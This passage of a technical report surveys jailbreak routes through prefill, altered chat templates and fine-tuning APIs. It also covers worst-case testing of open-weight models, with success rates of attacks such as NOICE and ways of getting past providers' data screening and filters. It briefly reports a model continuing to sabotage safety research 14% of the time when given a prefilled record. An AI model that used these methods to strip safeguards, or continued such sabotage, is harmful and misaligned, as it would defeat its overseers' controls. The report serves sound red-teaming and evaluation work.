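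The requests were for general information rather than help with specialist technical problems, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues expect that most were, because the same models usually answer harmless questions accurately.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the final answer, and special markers separate the two. This gives the caller two places to put a prefill.

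When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the models' reasoning, several models wrote harmful instructions there and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because the instructions were usually detailed and well organised. That is right for a downloaded model, whose user can read everything it writes, but it would be wrong for a hosted service that hides the reasoning, because the caller would see only the refusal. For example, Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

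GPT-OSS resisted prefilled reasoning fairly well, with an any-strategy rate of 25% on the 120-billion-parameter version. When the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section and prefilled the final answer instead, the rate rose to at least 99%. Most of the model's resistance evidently depended on being able to reason about the request.

Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS less capable, though. On a set of mathematics problems it normally solves 96.2% of the time, almost all strategies lowered its accuracy by 10 to 54 points. That loss may not matter to an attacker who only wants facts. The researchers also wrote a prefill that imitated the way GPT-OSS assesses a request but concluded that the request was safe. This strategy succeeded 92.2% of the time and lowered mathematics accuracy by only 4.8 points. Against Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general strategy succeeded 32.4% of the time,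 while a similar tailored prefill succeeded 54.8% of the time. Cutting the reasoning short after the tailored prefill raised that to 83.8%. The researchers did little prompt engineering for either model's prefill, so a model's resistance to general prefills doesn't reliably show how well it would resist an attacker who had briefly studied it.

Prefill can bypass refusals as effectively as editing them out of the weights. Edited copies of GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next Instruct and Qwen3-Next Thinking answered 98.3%, 91.6% and 78.2% of the requests, respectively. For each original model, at least one prefill strategy worked on roughly the same share. The quality of the answers differed more. A judge model rated the prefilled GPT-OSS answers better than the edited copy's in 86.9% of comparisons, but it usually rated the edited Qwen models' answers better than the prefilled ones.

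*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (September 2026) tested the effects of answer prefills and invented reasoning in 1,800 cases on three frontier models. Each case had no answer prefill, a fixed one or one suited to the request, with or without invented reasoning. Invented reasoning alone had essentially no effect. It raised the attack success rate when added to an answer prefill, even where the interface had no separate place for reasoning and the attacker had to fake one inside the answer. Success rates differed greatly among the three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the attacks in every condition, so a model can accept prefill without being easy to attack.

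### Hosted models and the providers in front of them

On a hosted model, the caller can use prefill only if the provider allows it. Li and colleagues chose six hosted models that allowed prefill and sent them 520 harmful requests. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded. One fixed prefill succeeded on 57% of requests to DeepSeek V3, 49% to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When an attacking model revised the prefill after each failure, the rates rose to 99.6%, 88% and 12%. Some of that increase must come from the additional tries.

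Prefill alone had low success rates on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it strengthened another attack. An existing attack that rewrites the user's request succeeded 64% of the time on that model without prefill, 74% with the fixed prefill and 86% with the revised one. Testers should try prefill in combination with other attacks, especially on models that seem to resist it. Claude's answers also often broke off after a few words, which suggested to the researchers that an external filter was stopping them, so the figures may reflect the service's defenses more than the model's.

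Those models are now old, and Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its API in February 2026. In a more recent test for Trend Micro, Do sent each model 420 probes requesting malicious code or the hidden system prompt. The article counts 11 models but reports results for only the ten below.

| Model | Route | Prefill accepted? | Successful probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 66 (15.7%) |
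| Claude 4 Sonnet | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 35 (8.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | Yes | 14 (3.3%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | Yes | 13 (3.1%) |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 6 (1.4%) |
| Qwen3-30B-instruct | Self-hosted | Yes | 3 (0.7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 2 (0.5%) |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Google Vertex AI | No | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AWS Bedrock | No | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWS Bedrock | No | 0 |

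The three zeros at the bottom aren't evidence about the models, because Google and Amazon rejected the requests before the models received them. With prefill available, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis reached a 90% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, and FAR.AI's researchers came close to 100% on a version of DeepSeek-R1. Someone who read "DeepSeek-R1: 0%" would wrongly expect the downloaded model to resist these attacks. A dash would be more accurate, like the one xAI used for system-message attacks in its apps.

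The success rates for the other seven models are hard to interpret because Do reports no run without prefill. One of the published successes is a one-line textbook demonstration of a web attack, which a model might well write without prefill. The 3.3% for Qwen3-32B also can't be compared with FAR.AI's rates, because Do counts individual probes, while FAR.AI counts requests for which at least one of many prefills worked.

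The test shows that access to prefill varies by provider. OpenAI blocks prefill on its own API, but Do's requests to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini succeeded on Azure through a proxy. Google accepted prefill for Gemini and rejected it for Claude 4.6 Opus. Common programs for running a downloaded model, such as Ollama and vLLM, accept it by default. Readers therefore can't tell whether they are exposed from a report that names only the model.

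An API may also accept the caller's prefill but treat it as a finished message and have the model start a new one, in which it can still refuse. A tester can check for this with a harmless request by ending the prefill mid-word and seeing whether the model completes the word.

### Anthropic's removal of prefill

OpenAI had already declined to offer prefill. Do quotes an OpenAI engineer who regretted this because prefill is useful, but explained that it "gets around some of our policy/safety training". Anthropic used to recommend prefill to developers but dropped support for it with Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Prefilled requests to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return an error. Developers who want a fixed format can use a structured-output setting instead.

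Anthropic distinguishes partial-turn prefill, in which the model completes an unfinished answer, from full-turn prefill, in which the caller invents whole earlier answers and the model writes the next one. Anthropic removed only partial-turn prefill, the more powerful of the two, and outside users generally can't use it on Opus 4.6 or newer models. Full-turn prefill needs only an API that lets the caller re-send the conversation.

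Since September 2026, Anthropic has also restricted some changes to earlier turns. On Claude Fable 5.1, the API checks whether anything before a saved block of the model's reasoning has changed. If it has, the API rejects the request by default for accounts created on or after August 31. The check depends on those reasoning blocks, so it may not stop a caller who invents a history that contains none.

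Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 follows the same distinction. Anthropic's automated auditor, a model that probes other models for bad behaviour, could still use partial-turn prefill. But Anthropic told the scoring model not to count bad behaviour after such a prefill toward many of the scores, because it offers no opportunity for real-world misuse. The card therefore reports a score that covers only full-turn prefill, on which Opus 4.6 did slightly better than Opus 4.5.

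The trend didn't last. Four months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was "somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks". The company ran about 2,900 audit sessions on each model, and a judge scored how concerning the behaviour was from 1 to 10. On full-turn prefill, Mythos 5's average score was about as bad as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6's and worse than those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. These averages can't be compared with FAR.AI's percentages because they aren't attack success rates.

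The UK AI Security Institute found a larger difference when it gave models a record in which they had apparently begun to sabotage AI safety research, and watched what they did next. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Without such a record, Mythos 5 didn't sabotage the research. Anthropic considers the behaviour neither fully new nor actively dangerous, and the Institute is unsure what it means for real use.

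This result matters for Fable 5's API customers because the model has the same weights as Mythos 5, and its general availability didn't require customers to give up control of earlier turns. Fable 5's external filters may catch some attacks, but the main audit did not include them.

### Whether a closed route belongs in a system card

Partial-turn prefill is a harder case because ordinary customers can't use it on newer Claude models. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for leaving it out of the misuse scores, since a system card should describe the risks people actually face. If a model fails only under an attack that nobody outside the company can carry out, counting that attack would make the product look more dangerous than it is. It would also penalise a developer for removing customers' access to prefill while keeping it for its own research.

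Do advises companies to test with prefill even where their API blocks it, because a change of settings or a move to another provider may make it available again. If that happens, the company can't quickly make the weights safer, and customers would have no warning of how the model behaves unless the test results had been reported.

Prefill results also help explain results on other surfaces. By the ordering rule, the success rate of the strongest prefill attack is an upper bound on the success rate of attacks through the plain API behind the same filters. A model that resists prefill has probably learned more than how to open with a refusal. This matters even without an attacker writing the model's words because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out in Anthropic's card, a model may start on something harmful after misunderstanding the user and then have to stop when the misunderstanding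 becomes clear.

It is better to publish the figure separately, with a label saying that it comes from a route closed to customers and the date the developer last checked that it was closed. Readers who use only the developer's API can then ignore it. It makes sense to leave the figure out of the combined misuse score, but if it is omitted altogether, readers can't tell whether Anthropic made the model itself more resistant to partial-turn prefill or only blocked the requests.

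### Leaving out or changing the chat template

Trained refusals are less dependable on a raw completion endpoint, because the model learned them from requests wrapped in the chat template's markers. The caller of a raw endpoint can send any text, so the model's behaviour there depends on how far the training carries over to text without those markers. Some of it usually does, but the training doesn't directly reward a refusal in the middle of what looks like an article or a manual. The 2024 ChatBug paper was an early account of this weakness, which arises because developers train the model to follow a template that callers don't have to use.

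More recent tests use templates that an attacker has altered rather than removed. The empty reasoning section that worked against GPT-OSS is one example, because it changed the format as well as the words. When Struppek and colleagues instead left out the reasoning section entirely, the success rate remained high, but the answers were generally less detailed. They also found that placing the end-of-reasoning marker before the prefill worked well on DeepSeek-R1 and earlier Qwen3 models, while newer Qwen models largely ignored the misplaced marker and reasoned anyway. This is some evidence that training can make a model less sensitive to tampering with its format, though other prefills still worked on those newer models.

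Dotsinski and Eustratiadis combined the two approaches by placing computer-optimised text inside the assistant's part of the template. When a single text had to work for many requests, one version of this attack on Llama-3.1-8B had a success rate up to 64 points higher than a standard method that puts such text in the user's message. Developing the attack requires access to the weights, but the result shows that the same kind of text can have a very different effect depending on whether it is in the user's message or the assistant's part of the template.

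A test of a raw endpoint should include the following conditions, with the same requests and number of attempts in each:

- the ordinary chat endpoint;
- the raw endpoint with the correct template typed in by the tester;
- the raw endpoint with no template;
- the raw endpoint with parts of the template missing or in the wrong place.

The run with the typed template is a control. If its results differ from those of the chat endpoint, something else has changed, perhaps a filter or a hidden system prompt, and the tester has to find out what before attributing a change in behaviour to the missing template. The tester should also include harmless requests, because a model without a template may respond to a question by writing more questions, which a judge could mistake for safe behaviour.

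A caller can also use the typed template to prefill a response. If the endpoint treats typed markers as real ones, the caller can write out a conversation and stop partway through the assistant's turn. Blocking prefill on the chat endpoint therefore doesn't prevent it if the provider also offers raw completions for the same model on such an endpoint. This method doesn't work on endpoints that read typed markers as ordinary characters.

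Fewer hosted services now offer this kind of access to leading models, but it hasn't disappeared. In August 2026 Anthropic removed its old Text Completions API from version 1.0 of its Python library. The endpoint may still work, so a tester should check by sending it a request directly. The gateway OpenRouter has offered text completion for at least one base model, as the study of affect in language models showed. Anyone running downloaded weights has this access, because they assemble the text themselves and can leave out whatever they like.

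## Testing models that customers can fine-tune through an API

A fine-tuning API lets customers change a closed model's weights without holding a copy of the model, whereas prefill and altered templates leave the weights unchanged. The customer uploads a file of example conversations, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer calls that version like any other model. Most customers want a particular tone or format, or fewer mistakes on a narrow task. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

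Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the customer's example answers. In preference tuning, the customer supplies two answers to each prompt and marks the better one, and the model learns to favour answers like it. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, and training rewards those that score well with a grader the customer sets up.

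### Where the provider can intervene

The provider runs the whole process and can step in at four points. It can screen the uploaded data for harmful content. It can constrain the training, for instance by mixing in examples of refusals. It can test the tuned version before the customer can use it, and it can filter its answers afterwards.

OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. The guide doesn't give the thresholds. Microsoft, which also sells tuning of OpenAI's models, checks both the training data and the tuned model, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. None of these checks is completely reliable. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on GPT-4 that defeated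 all four kinds of protection by teaching the model to communicate in a cipher.

A refusal rate measured before tuning can't describe the tuned model, because the weights are different. There is also some theory about why the difference tends to be for the worse. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how a step of supervised training changes the chance *s* that a model's answer will be safe. In a simplified case, the change at a given point in the answer is proportional to

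*s*(1 − *s*) × (*D* − *sC*₁ + (1 − *s*)*C*₂).

*D* measures how strongly the customer's data push the model towards safe or unsafe wording. *C*₁ and *C*₂ measure how concentrated the model's safe and unsafe wordings are, and are high if it nearly always uses the same words. When *s* is close to 1, the negative term outweighs the last one, so further training undoes some of the model's safety training unless the new data push the other way. This effect is stronger if the model refuses in stock phrases, as some models do. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that a single sentence made up 38.4% of GPT-4o's responses to a set of harmful requests.

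Huang and colleagues checked the theory by training all of a model's weights, whereas Microsoft's service trains far fewer parameters to save money. But the lighter method isn't safer. When Yoon and colleagues attacked the open-weight model Llama-3.1 8B both ways, the success rate was 63.3% when training all the weights and 84.6% with the lighter method.

### Accidental loss after ordinary tuning

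A company that tunes a model for customer service can make it help with weapons without intending to or noticing. To measure this risk, a tester has to tune the model as an honest customer would, using several ordinary datasets and the provider's default settings, then send the same harmful requests to the original and each tuned version. The system prompt should match the one in the training data, because Microsoft tells customers to run tuned models that way.

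*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used five harmless fine-tuning jobs that would make a reasonable starting set. Two teach general helpfulness, and the others cover proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching.

Results may vary widely between fine-tuning jobs. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 ordinary helpful answers, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 8.6% to 4.3%. They suspect that OpenAI moderates tuned models more strictly. If so, the weights could have become less safe even though the service became safer, and the result is weak evidence about the model behind the filters.

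Yoon and colleagues got a very different result when they used preference tuning to reduce needless refusals, a change many customers might want. Before tuning, Llama-3.1 8B refused 22 of 250 safe prompts (8.8%). Tuning cut that rate to 0.4%, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 11.3% to 87.3%. A customer who measured only needless refusals would have missed that increase.

That test used a small open-weight model without a provider's checks, so a hosted model might do better. But the data would not have looked suspicious to a provider. A report should therefore give each job's result separately, because an average over five jobs could make one ruined model look like a slight general decline. It should also include at least one preference-tuning job if the service offers that method.

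### Deliberate removal on a stated budget

An attacker chooses training data to do as much damage as possible, so testing for deliberate removal of safeguards means searching for the strongest attack within limits on the number of examples, the money spent and the number of jobs submitted. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, and *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reported a similar result for GPT-4. Providers now screen training data more carefully, so more recent attacks have had to get past the screening.

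*Jailbreak-Tuning*, a 2025 FAR.AI study by Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, tested fine-tuning attacks on the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers tune, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The main experiments used 100 harmful examples hidden among thousands of harmless ones. In jailbreak-tuning, the harmful examples also contain a jailbreak, which the attacker uses again when prompting the tuned model. A fine-tuning job cost $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours.

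The researchers scored answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. The reported scores are averages of quality, so 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of requests succeeded. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after fine-tuning on plain harmful examples, and 0.7 or more when the examples included an innocuous style instruction, which isn't a jailbreak by itself. The strongest type of jailbreak-tuning scored close to 1 on nearly every model. Without fine-tuning, several strong jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

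Of the four OpenAI models, all but GPT-4.1 mini kept roughly their original scores on a test of general knowledge, so the attack usually removed refusals without much loss of knowledge. The study did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, and it covered questions and answers rather than agents.

OpenAI and Amazon moderated the training data in these experiments, but Google's Vertex AI didn't, so an attacker could fine-tune its models on harmful examples alone. Compared with the diluted data, this raised the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash by around 50 points out of 100 and those of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 10 to 20 points.

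The attack by Kazdan and colleagues, called NOICE, used no harmful examples at all. It trains the model to keep refusing and then answer anyway. To see how this differs from earlier attacks, let *R* be a refusal at the start of an answer and *H* a harmful answer to request *x*:

P(*H* | *x*) = P(*H* | *R*, *x*) P(*R* | *x*) + P(*H* | not *R*, *x*) P(not *R* | *x*).

Earlier attacks with harmless data made models less likely to open with a refusal. The NOICE attack leaves the refusal in place and raises the chance of a harmful answer after it. Llama-3-8B still opened with a refusal 86% of the time after the attack, compared with 91% before. When the researchers forced it to start with a refusal, it gave harmful answers 65% of the time, up from 4%. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would have classified this model as safe.

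With 1,000 examples, NOICE succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o and 72% of requests to Claude 3 Haiku. The GPT-4o result shows why a tester needs more than one attack. Two older attacks that used harmless data succeeded on 1.3% and 6% of requests to GPT-4o, below the 8.6% rate for the untuned model, and OpenAI blocked a fine-tuning job that used openly harmful data. A tester who made only those three attempts would have concluded that tuning GPT-4o was safe. OpenAI paid the researchers a bug bounty for NOICE.

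In April 2026, Yoon and colleagues attacked all four OpenAI models that officially supported DPO, using ten harmless preference pairs like those a customer would submit to reduce needless refusals. The table's rates for these models before tuning are calculated from the increases the researchers report.

| Study | Model | Examples | Training cost | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
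| Kazdan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | About $85 | 8.6% | 57% |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku | 1,000 | Not given | 1.3% | 72% |
| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 10 | $1.70 | About 12% | 59% |
| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 10 | $1.70 | About 7% | 70% |
| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | $0.30 | About 10% | 55% |
| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano | 10 | $0.10 | About 6% | 82% |

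Both studies used the same 300 harmful requests but different judge models, so small differences between their results mean nothing, though the fall in cost is real. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* tells customers that ten examples aren't enough "to noticeably influence model responses". That may be good advice for teaching a model a writing style, but it's a poor guide to safety.

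Neither study gives a full count of the jobs it took to get these results. This matters because every rejected job gives the provider a chance to notice the attacker. For example, Murphy and colleagues had to replace their harmless filler text on Amazon's service after the moderation system flagged their first choice. A report should count rejected jobs as well as accepted ones.

### How often the defences fail

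Data screening works best against data that is openly harmful. In tests by Kazdan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 90% of a harmful training set but only 10.2% of the NOICE data. It also flagged 9.8% of the harmless dataset from which they built the NOICE data, so no threshold on the share flagged could separate the two. OpenAI can evidently learn to recognise some published attacks, since Yoon and colleagues found that, on the GPT-4.1 models, it consistently blocked one older attack that used harmless data.

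Kazdan and colleagues also tried having the original model write the first 15 tokens of each answer before the tuned model took over. On open-weight models, this cut the success rate of earlier harmless-data attacks from 37–73% to 10–17%. NOICE still succeeded 29–60% of the time, because it relies on the answer opening with a refusal, which the original model supplied. When Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, filtered the finished answers, NOICE succeeded 31–47% of the time, probably because the opening refusal led the classifier to pass harmful answers.

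Testing the tuned model is hard because many attacks appear only when the attacker uses a particular trigger or code. To address this, Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the training data, query the model before and after tuning, and adapt a standard set of harmful requests to any trigger it found. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran the agent 20 times on each of eight attacks and five harmless jobs, all with OpenAI models.

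With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Running the standard harmful requests alone detected 19.4%, and reading the training data alone detected 23.1%. The agent also caught cipher attacks that had evaded simpler checks.

The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it represents one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. With no false alarms allowed, the same agent caught only 6.2% of attacks, while a version with fewer tools caught 45.3%. Some jobs counted as harmless had also damaged the model's safety by accident, and a provider might be right to stop those.

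Even if these error rates are accurate, automatic blocking would frustrate customers. Suppose one job in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 jobs, the agent would catch 56 of the 100 attacks and flag 999 of the 99,900 legitimate jobs, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. Using the agent to pick jobs for a human to review makes more sense.

Attackers can also try again. If each malicious job had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of five went undetected would be 1 − 0.562⁵, or about 94%. In practice, a provider could ban the account after the first detection, and audits of similar data wouldn't be independent. But the detection rate for single jobs still overstates the chance of stopping an attacker with several accounts.

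### Which models customers can still tune

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, according to its *Deprecations* page. New organisations lost access on May 7, 2026, and customers who hadn't recently used a tuned model lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027. The supervised service was already limited to the GPT-4.1 family, and OpenAI scheduled the smallest of those models for removal in October. OpenAI doesn't mention attacks in the notice, and Tessl, a software company that covered the closure, attributes it to newer models needing less tuning.

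Microsoft still lets customers fine-tune GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and the reasoning model o4-mini. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, customers can also tune GPT-5, but only by invitation. OpenAI plans to remove that version of GPT-5 from its own API on December 11, 2026. The only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is still Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. No Claude Fable or GPT-6 model appears on any of these lists.

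OpenAI has left the fine-tuning business, but Google still offers supervised tuning of Gemini and, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, preference tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash in its examples. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that only 2.5 models were listed and asked for access to a 3.1 model. Google may have opened newer models to tuning since then, so a tester should check the current list.

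### Comparing a tunable closed model with an open one

Murphy and colleagues argue that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", an equally capable model that will help with anything. On this view, offering a fine-tuning API is nearly as dangerous as publishing the weights.

The argument is strong for refusals. The attack by Yoon and colleagues succeeded on 70% of requests to GPT-4.1 through the API, which is within the range they got on Llama-3.1 8B with full control of the weights. By the ordering rule, someone with a model's weights can do at least as well as a customer who can only fine-tune it. But if a few dollars can remove most refusals through the API, having the weights adds little on this measure.

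The provider still has the powers that Toh and Jain list for hosted models, such as monitoring use and cutting off accounts, and it also has the training file and the payment details. But there is little evidence of how well providers use these powers. Yoon and colleagues collected five answers from each tuned model to each of 300 harmful requests. The tuned GPT-4.1 gave about 1,050 harmful answers out of 1,500, and OpenAI apparently didn't cut off access to the model before the researchers had finished.

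How much revocation helps depends on how long the harm takes. If a provider has a chance *d* each day of noticing a malicious model and shutting it down, the model lasts 1/*d* days on average, or ten days if the daily chance is 10%. A fraud operation that needs a model for months would have to keep replacing it. Someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon needs the model only for an afternoon, and still has the instructions after the provider closes the account.

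The "evil twin" claim is about right for harms that need only a few answers, unless filters block those answers in real time. It overstates the risk from harms that need a model to keep running. It also leaves out the provider's ability to close the whole service, as OpenAI is doing, although OpenAI lets existing tuned models run until it retires their base models. The models on offer, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old enough that an attacker would probably find a recent open-weight model more useful for many purposes, and no provider would be monitoring its use.

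### What the fine-tuning row should state

Developers sometimes attack their own model by fine-tuning it before they publish its weights. A provider that sells tuning should run a similar test through its own service, with its screening and filters switched on, and report the results in the system card. The row for this surface should state:

- which snapshots customers can tune, by which methods and on which hosts, and whether access is open or by invitation;
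- the rate of harmful answers before tuning and after each of several named ordinary jobs;
- the highest rate the testers reached by deliberate attack, with the number of examples, the cost, and the number of jobs submitted and rejected;
- how many attacks and how many legitimate jobs the provider's checks stopped, as counts as well as percentages;
- which external safeguards remain on tuned models, and how long the provider took to detect and disable the testers' models.

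Reports should give refusal rates with and without the external safeguards, so that readers can tell a change in the weights from a stricter filter. They should also identify the stage of training at which the model was tested. OpenAI saves a usable version after each of the last three passes through the data, and Microsoft lets customers tune an already tuned model again, so a single job can lead to several models with different refusal rates.

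## Testing models whose weights can be downloaded

A developer can monitor use and revoke access when it offers fine-tuning as a service, but not once it publishes the model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then change everything from the system prompt to the weights. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, it can publish a better version, but it can't recall the old one.

External safeguards also become optional. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and honest companies may well install it, but an attacker will leave it out. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use cybersecurity help, provider filters and switches to a fallback model produced 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals (99.5%) recorded for closed models. Some of those models might have refused anyway if the filter hadn't acted first, so the figure doesn't show how they would behave without filters.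 But a refusal rate measured on a hosted service may measure almost only its filters. The same applies to hosted open-weight models. All ten refusals recorded for MiMo V2.6 Pro came from the host's filter, which a person running the model at home wouldn't have.

For a downloadable model, the refusal rate matters much less than what the model can do once its refusals are removed and how much work it takes to remove them.

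### A procedure for the worst case

A developer can work through four steps before publishing the weights:

1. Remove the model's refusals and measure its dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon.
2. Train it further towards harm, with the skills, data and money that a capable attacker would have.
3. Run the same tests on models that people can already download.
4. Decide whether to release it, using both the absolute scores and the comparison.

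The second step depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) recommends describing this attacker before testing, under six headings: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise a developer can report that an attack failed without making clear that the test covered only what a hobbyist could do in a weekend.

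To see what the comparison measures, let *W*(*m*) be the highest score on a dangerous-capability test that an attacker with a given budget could reach by modifying model *m*. Releasing *m* raises the best score available to that attacker by

*W*(*m*) − max *W*(*e*),

where *e* stands for each model already available, or by nothing if the difference is negative. Weak attacks on *m* make the release look safer than it is, and weak attacks on the existing models make it look more dangerous.

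### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI followed roughly this procedure before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe attacks on the 120-billion-parameter version in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

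The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to use a web browser and trained on specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. The hacking version trained on 264 security exercises with access to a terminal.

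On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the released model would have revealed nothing about its knowledge of the subject. Even after the training, the model fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI used o3 as a reference point because it had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology. A model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four other tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

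The hacking version improved little. Its gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for reasons such as managing its time badly and giving up too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

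On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI hadn't trained those models towards harm, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss would add. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

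The study is good evidence of what an attacker could achieve with OpenAI's methods in 2025. It is weaker evidence of the most an attacker could achieve, because the specialist datasets were small and the tools around the model were simple. OpenAI also tested a near-final version of the model, not the released one.

Outside experts reviewed the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the experts made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. One reviewer, the evaluation organisation METR (2025), stated that it had not assessed the merits of releasing the weights, so its involvement doesn't imply approval of the release.

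### When the comparison with existing models is too lenient

A developer that considers only what its own release adds to existing models can justify a small increase in risk each time, even as the increases add up. If each new open model is allowed to beat the best existing one by 3 points on a dangerous-capability test, ten releases can raise the available level by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk too.

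The absolute level of biology capability in AI models has risen a good deal since that study. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biological filters on the API switched off. The model exceeded every human expert score on SecureBio's static tests of biology knowledge, though the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. Zhang cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year in general capability. If the same lag applies to biology, which is far from certain, open models with similar scores would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on a 2025 comparison with o3 when releasing a model now.

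The AI company Thinking Machines used a broader test for its Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's internal evaluations, testing by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study of the worst case. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Inkling was less capable than the most dangerous open models, but the company also asked whether its multimodality, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful capabilities easier to use. This is a sensible addition because a model that scores no higher than its rivals could still help more attackers if it is much easier to run or retrain.

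### Why OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of gpt-oss further trained to label content according to a written policy. A company might use one as an external safeguard for another model. OpenAI advises against using them as chatbots, but nobody can enforce that advice on a downloaded model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) therefore reports how they behave in chat.

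The table gives the share of unsafe answers on some of OpenAI's harder conversations, calculated from the safe shares that OpenAI reports.

| Category | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 5.0% | 13.6% | 10.7% | 16.5% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 9.0% | 16.9% | 10.1% | 14.0% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 18.3% | 20.8% | 25.6% | 34.3% |
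| Personal data | 11.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| Sexual content about minors | 3.3% | 5.5% | 13.4% | 3.3% |

OpenAI's description of the models as generally on par with the originals, with minor declines in certain categories, understates the decline on self-harm. The larger model's rate of unsafe answers to users who expressed intent to harm themselves nearly tripled. The results are still useful because a company that ignores the advice can see which risks it is taking on.

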